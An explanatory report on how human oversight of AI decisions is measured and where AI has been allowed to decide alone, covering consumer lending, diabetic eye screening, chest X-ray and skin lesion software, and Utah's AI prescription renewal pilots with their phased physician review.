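An underwriter who notices that the AI keeps misreading gaps in self-employed people's income can correct the files on his desk. To protect other applicants, he needs to be able to suspend refusals based on those gaps, or quickly reach someone who can. Gaube and colleagues describe this as systemic oversight, in which people look at results across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. In banks and clinics, such oversight is still largely a proposal, and there is little evidence of how often reviewers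 would use the power to suspend decisions. Employees may fear being punished for halting a profitable system by mistake, so the institution would also have to protect those who stop it in good faith.

### Measuring the reviewers

The easiest measure of a reviewer is how often she overrides the AI, but the figure is almost meaningless by itself. Suppose two banks each have an AI that proposes 10,000 refusals, and underwriters at both banks override 2% of them:

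| | Good model, careful underwriters | Poor model, inattentive underwriters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals proposed | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals overridden | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong refusals sent to applicants | 0 | 1,800 |

To tell the two apart, each bank could ask experienced underwriters to reassess 200 of the signed refusals without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first underwriter's decision. They would find no wrong refusals at the first bank and about 37 at the second. If a bank instead set a target for overrides, its underwriters could meet it by overturning correct refusals.

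The bank also has to check whether the overrides were right by tracking how those loans turned out. If the applicants whom the model refused and the underwriters approved repay about as often as similar borrowers whom the model approved, the overrides were probably sound. If a quarter of them default, the underwriters are making things worse. This comparison is slow, and it doesn't cover the refusals that the underwriters left in place. The blind reassessment checks those, though the experienced underwriters who do it may share their colleagues' mistakes.

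Time per case is quicker to collect. A very low figure is strong evidence of nominal review, but a high one proves little, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. She may do this if she knows that her manager is tracking her time.

Successful appeals can reveal wrong refusals, but few people appeal, so an insurer that counts only reversals on appeal could greatly underestimate how often its reviewers are wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that in May 2023 the chair of a House of Representatives committee wrote to Cigna that the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions suggested patients were paying for care they shouldn't have to pay for. Yet Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. PBS, citing federal data, reports that customers across US insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals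 in 2021.

Cigna's scorecards showed its doctors how quickly they had cleared their cases. If the scorecards had also shown how many of each doctor's refusals an independent colleague considered wrong, the doctors would have had a reason to open the files.

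## Where has AI been allowed to decide alone, and what happened?

Some lenders and health services let AI make decisions without human review. Lenders use it to approve and refuse consumer credit. In medicine, regulators have allowed it to screen for diabetic eye disease, report normal chest X-rays and clear harmless skin lesions. Utah plans to let it renew prescriptions on its own, but physicians there were still approving every renewal in October 2026.

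### Credit cards and personal loans

Upstart, a US company whose models decide on personal loans for banks and credit unions, reported in its annual report for 2024 that 91% of loans were fully automated. For a personal loan, this means Upstart required no human involvement from the applicant's first request for a rate until the money was paid out.

The percentage covers only loans that borrowers received, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person read. But a lender that doesn't have staff review approvals, where its own money is at risk, has little commercial reason to have them review refusals. The lending bank must still give refused applicants reasons, and the bank or the investors who buy the loan lose money if the borrower defaults.

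In 2019 the CFPB published a comparison that Upstart had supplied under an agreement with the agency. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. The comparison did not include human underwriters. Lawyers at Relman Colfax, who monitored Upstart's lending for two advocacy groups, later found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. They looked for an alternative model with a smaller gap, but by their final report in 2024 they and Upstart still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow the gap.

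Upstart's loans from 2021 and early 2022 returned less to investors than its models had predicted, as pandemic support ended and prices rose. An error in a model's economic forecast affects every loan the model approves in a given month. Human underwriters can also misjudge the economy at the same time, but they are less likely to all be wrong by the same amount.

The British payday lender Wonga, whose software decided on small, short-term loans within minutes, had a much worse record. In October 2014, after the FCA found that it had not adequately checked whether customers could afford their loans, Wonga agreed to write off £220 million owed by 330,000 people. It collapsed in 2018. Nearly 400,000 former customers had valid claims for compensation, and Wonga was clearly liable, but it had run out of money. In 2020 they received 4.3% of what it owed them.

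The FCA responded by capping the cost of payday loans, not by requiring an underwriter for each one. From January 2015 it limited interest and fees to 0.8% of the loan per day and the total cost to 100% of the amount borrowed. The cap reduces the harm of a wrong approval, whether software or a person made it. A borrower wrongly approved for a £200 loan can now owe at most £400.

Wrong refusals are harder to count, and most public evidence of them comes from individual complaints. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled on the case of a man whom the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused credit for an online purchase. The software had scored him on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, and nobody had looked at his income or credit history. The tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional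 fine of €100,000 to enforce the order.

Berlin's data-protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit rating. The bank was fined for failing to explain the rejection when he asked, not for automating the decision. In New York, customers complained in 2019 that Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. The state's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, but its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

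In Berlin and New York, a person who could look up the customer's case and explain it would have helped, even after the decision. The Finnish lender's problem was in the scoring itself, and an underwriter who saw only the man's score would probably have refused him too.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to give a result for this damage without a clinician interpreting the image. An assistant in a primary-care office photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or calls for a retest in 12 months. It cannot prescribe treatment and doesn't check for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage.

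Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the device at ten primary-care sites in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018). They compared its results for 819 patients with specialist readings of more detailed images:

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Device referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Device recommended testing in a year | 25 | 556 |

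The device caught 87% of the patients who needed a specialist. The 65 patients with false alarms had to make an extra visit, where the specialist could correct the mistake. The 25 patients it missed had no reason to question their results, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so for many of them the next annual test would come in time. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device.

*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim et al., 2022) compared a rival product, EyeArt, with ophthalmologists who gave the same patients an ordinary eye examination through dilated pupils. EyeArt detected 96% of the eyes with more than mild disease, and the ophthalmologists detected 28%. But it also wrongly flagged about 12% of the healthy eyes, while the ophthalmologists raised hardly any false alarms. EyeArt's maker sponsored the trial that supplied the data.

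These results do not hold for every product or group of patients. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening systems on 311,604 images from US veterans, and the share of disease each system caught ranged from 51% to 86%. A clinic therefore needs to know the error rate of the product it is buying, preferably measured on patients like its own.

The best argument for the device is that many patients otherwise go without the test. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to a specialist. Within six months, every patient in the AI group had been screened, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist. All the participants were younger than the FDA's authorisation allows.

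Digital Diagnostics has accepted liability for LumineticsCore, but that has not led to wide use. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only 15,097 US insurance claims for autonomous eye screening between January 2021 and June 2023, although more than 30 million people in the country have diabetes. Payment may be part of the reason. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) points out that Medicare usually pays for a clinician's work on each visit, whereas most of an autonomous system's costs come before it is used on its first patient. It also reports that Medicare proposed in July to move 21 codes for clinical software, including eye screening, to a separate payment track in 2027.

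### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist. It may do so only when it finds nothing abnormal, with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others. Oxipit introduces the software to a hospital in stages, first running it on old images, then having radiologists check its reports, and only then letting it report alone.

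In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues estimated the effect of letting software report normal chest X-rays alone, using images from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had judged 1,100 of the images abnormal. The software would have reported ten of those as normal, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. The original radiologist reports had missed 28% of the abnormal images and 6.5% of the critical ones. Some of those misses may not have mattered, since a radiologist looking for pneumonia might leave an old rib fracture out of the report.

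At this accuracy, the software could clear only 120 X-rays, or 8% of the total, so radiologists would still have had to read the other 92%. A hospital can clear more by accepting more misses. In a second Danish study, of a different product, Plesner and colleagues (2024) found that the software could clear about a quarter of the normal X-rays while catching 99.9% of abnormal ones, or just over half while catching 98%.

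Both studies used old images, so no patient relied on the software's report. They measured its accuracy but not what happens to patients after a miss. Oxipit appears to have made no public promise like Digital Diagnostics's, so who pays for a missed tumour would depend on national law and the hospital's contract.

### Skin lesions in the English health service

General practitioners in England urgently refer patients with suspected skin cancer to a hospital. At some hospitals, staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens, and DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses it. If DERM classes the lesion as harmless, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the image. Lesions that DERM classes as suspicious or can't assess go to a dermatologist. DERM doesn't make the final diagnosis of cancer or choose the treatment.

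In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE considered DERM about as accurate as dermatologists working from photographs and expected it to roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that reach a dermatologist. NICE also wanted more evidence on patients with black or brown skin.

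News reports have described DERM as 99.9% accurate at ruling out melanoma. That figure is the share of cleared lesions that are not melanoma, and it is high partly because melanoma is rare. Suppose 1,000 patients have one lesion each, 20 of the lesions are melanomas, and DERM clears 600 lesions, including one melanoma. About 99.8% of the cleared lesions are not melanoma, but DERM has missed 5% of the melanomas. The 99.8% figure is more useful to a patient who has just received an all-clear, and the 5% figure is more useful to a hospital comparing DERM with its dermatologists.

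A missed melanoma can be fatal, and a patient may stop watching her mole once the hospital tells her it is harmless. A strict rule against letting AI make irreversible decisions alone would prohibit this use. NICE accepted it because dermatologists also miss melanomas, and because every patient with a harmless mole on the urgent list delays someone else's appointment. A patient harmed by a hospital's mistake normally claims against the NHS trust that runs the hospital, and the trust can then pursue the manufacturer.

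### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company that operates through a chatbot and employs physicians. Doctronic's prescription renewal service started in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced it as an evaluation of "autonomous AI". In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, although a physician was still reviewing every renewal at the time.

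The patient proves his identity and photographs his medicine bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a medicine or change a dose. These steps come from Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which also sets out how physicians would withdraw:

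| Phase | Cases | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

The third phase would depend heavily on sample size. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes five dangerous mistakes. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample has only about a 23% chance. Even if the sample includes a mistake, the reviewer has to recognise it, and the patient may already have taken the tablets.

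### Which medicines, and what the software can see

The list of about 190 medicines left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). The last exclusion was not strict, because the list included chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure medicine, and the memorandum proposed that patients taking it should have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill.

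Lisinopril and spironolactone are both on Doctronic's list. For the man who takes both, the software might do better than a physician signing from the clinic's outdated record, because Surescripts would probably show the spironolactone if a pharmacy had dispensed it. But Surescripts holds no potassium results, so the software would have to ask him whether he'd had the right blood tests and rely on his answer.

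The office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records but decided against it, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. A strict requirement could therefore exclude the people who most need the service. The office also argued that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics assume. Covering physicians often do only a limited review of each request in their queue, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

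The office acknowledged the comparison's main weakness, which is that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them, while a chatbot can do neither. Old test results also matter most in long-term illness. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note why any declined.

It also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the software should ask about bleeding, planned operations and new painkillers, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is worrying. Patients on these drugs would get a 30-day supply at first and see a physician after about 90 days. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

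### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions and judge whether the medicine still works. The board's head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

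The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), dates the letter to 20 April and argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every refill. That was a good answer to the risk in April, but it didn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients would get their medicine before any physician looked at the case.

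The dispute changed how Utah runs its pilots. The board now has a working group that advises the office. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that one member, the physician Bill Hamilton, stressed that the group's work is not a blanket approval of AI pilots.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Every renewal carries a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this person an accountable practitioner and says that licensing standards for clinicians are unchanged. The agreement, however, suspends enforcement of several licensing rules against a clinician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue her, but the state has agreed not to discipline her for putting her name on the software's renewals. In the later phases,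 the patient would know whom to complain about, but that physician would have little reason to check his case.

Doctronic officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the company's malpractice insurance explicitly covers its AI. Yet its terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says every participant must avoid broad disclaimers and have either malpractice insurance or enough money to self-insure.

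Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that the insurance is largely untested because courts have not yet decided whether the company shares a signing doctor's responsibility (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

### The first five months

The state published results in May. The software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered this appropriate in 69% of cases and too cautious in the rest. For 1,000 requests, that works out at:

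| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Passed the case on | Agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case on | Too cautious | 87 |

If the software had acted alone, the 65 patients in the second row would have received their medicine without the extra information the physician wanted, such as a laboratory result. Many would have been fine, and a second physician who reviewed their cases usually agreed with the software. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement rate to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

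The second review could only raise the agreement rate. No one reports a second look at the 655 renewals that the first physician approved, though a colleague might have objected to some of them. The choice of measure matters because a newer Utah pilot needs at least 95% agreement to move to its next phase, and Doctronic would meet that standard only on the second figure.

The sample was small, and the physicians who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in high agreement. They mostly reached the same conclusion as the AI, but they judged each renewal on the information it had collected, so the results don't show how often that information was incomplete.

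About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside security testers found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged these weaknesses unlikely to harm ordinary patients. A clean record over a few hundred cases is limited evidence, because 250 independent renewals without a dangerous error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%.

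The benefits are also unproven so far, and the office planned to measure them in later phases. Doctronic emphasises that patients who stop taking their medicines account for an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, but most such patients stop for reasons other than an expired prescription. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's commentary, describes a possible harm that agreement rates would not measure. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up, and a patient who renews by chatbot may skip it.

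TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office was in no hurry for the software to become less cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 over-cautious referrals in every 1,000 but could increase the 65 doubtful renewals. The existing results would not describe the system under its new settings.

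### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

In July Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon. In August its other founder, Matt Pavelle, confirmed that doctors were still in the loop, and in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every recommendation. The pilot was therefore an assisted workflow in practice, and "autonomous" described its goal.

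The state had meanwhile tightened the requirements for leaving the first phase. The original terms required 250 cases of any kind, so the software could have qualified mostly on cholesterol tablets and then renewed blood thinners unsupervised. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move to the next phase.

By August the office had started an independent review of Doctronic's results, but the review's findings do not appear to be public. In October the state named outside evaluators for its healthcare pilots, including Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center and the Coalition for Health AI. Doctronic's first term ended that month. The office could extend it but, according to its published answers, has not yet decided whether to do so.

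Utah approved three more pilots on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor therapy. The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its app can write new prescriptions. The app treats only mild to moderate acne and can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

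Physicians will review the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app will prescribe by itself and a physician will check each case within about a week, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). After that, a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians and must not have missed any case where the rules required one, Holland & Knight report. The second condition matters because a high agreement rate can include a dangerous mistake. An app that prescribed correctly for 99 patients and gave the hundredth a drug unsafe in pregnancy would have 99% agreement but would stay in the first phase.

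The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer does more harm and the harm is harder to undo. Nolla's pilot fits this rule better than Doctronic's, because a patient can stop using a cream that irritates her skin, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

### What the accepted cases share

Where lenders and hospitals have accepted autonomy, the AI usually has a narrow task and a known error rate, some cases go to a person, and someone accepts liability. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

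| Use | What the AI decides | What is known about its errors | When a person steps in | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Whether to lend, and often the price | Defaults, but rarely wrong refusals | On appeal, where the law or lender allows it | The lender |
| Eye screening | Refer now or test again in a year | Trial results, which vary by product | A specialist sees each referred patient | The developer, for LumineticsCore |
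| Chest X-rays | Which images are normal | Estimates from old images | A radiologist reads the rest | Depends on contract and national law |
| Skin lesions | Which lesions are harmless | Results from hospitals, with less evidence on darker skin | A dermatologist sees the rest | The hospital, which may pursue the maker |
| Doctronic in Utah | Nothing alone so far | Agreement with the company's own physicians | A physician approves every renewal | The company and named prescriber, untested in court |

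A narrow task makes the error rate meaningful. The eye device gives one of two answers, so researchers could count how often each was wrong. Nobody could produce such a count for a chatbot that discusses any symptom, because its errors would depend on what patients asked. Doctronic's task lies between the two. It has a simple choice, "renew or refer", but makes it for about 190 medicines with different dangers, so the state now counts each group of medicines separately.

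Access to a person protects patients who are wrongly flagged much better than those who are wrongly cleared. In all three kinds of device, a specialist sees the patients whom the software flags, so false alarms get a second look. Patients whom it clears go home with no reason to appeal, whereas a refused borrower at least knows that the decision went against her.

Patients whom the software clears therefore depend on the measured error rate for the protection that loan applicants get from appeals. Hospitals have to keep that measurement current, because a new camera or a software update can change the error rate. A hospital could have a dermatologist recheck a random sample of cleared lesions each month and call back any patient with a suspicious one. This would cost far less than having a dermatologist read every image, and it would give the hospital its own estimate of how many cancers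 the software misses.
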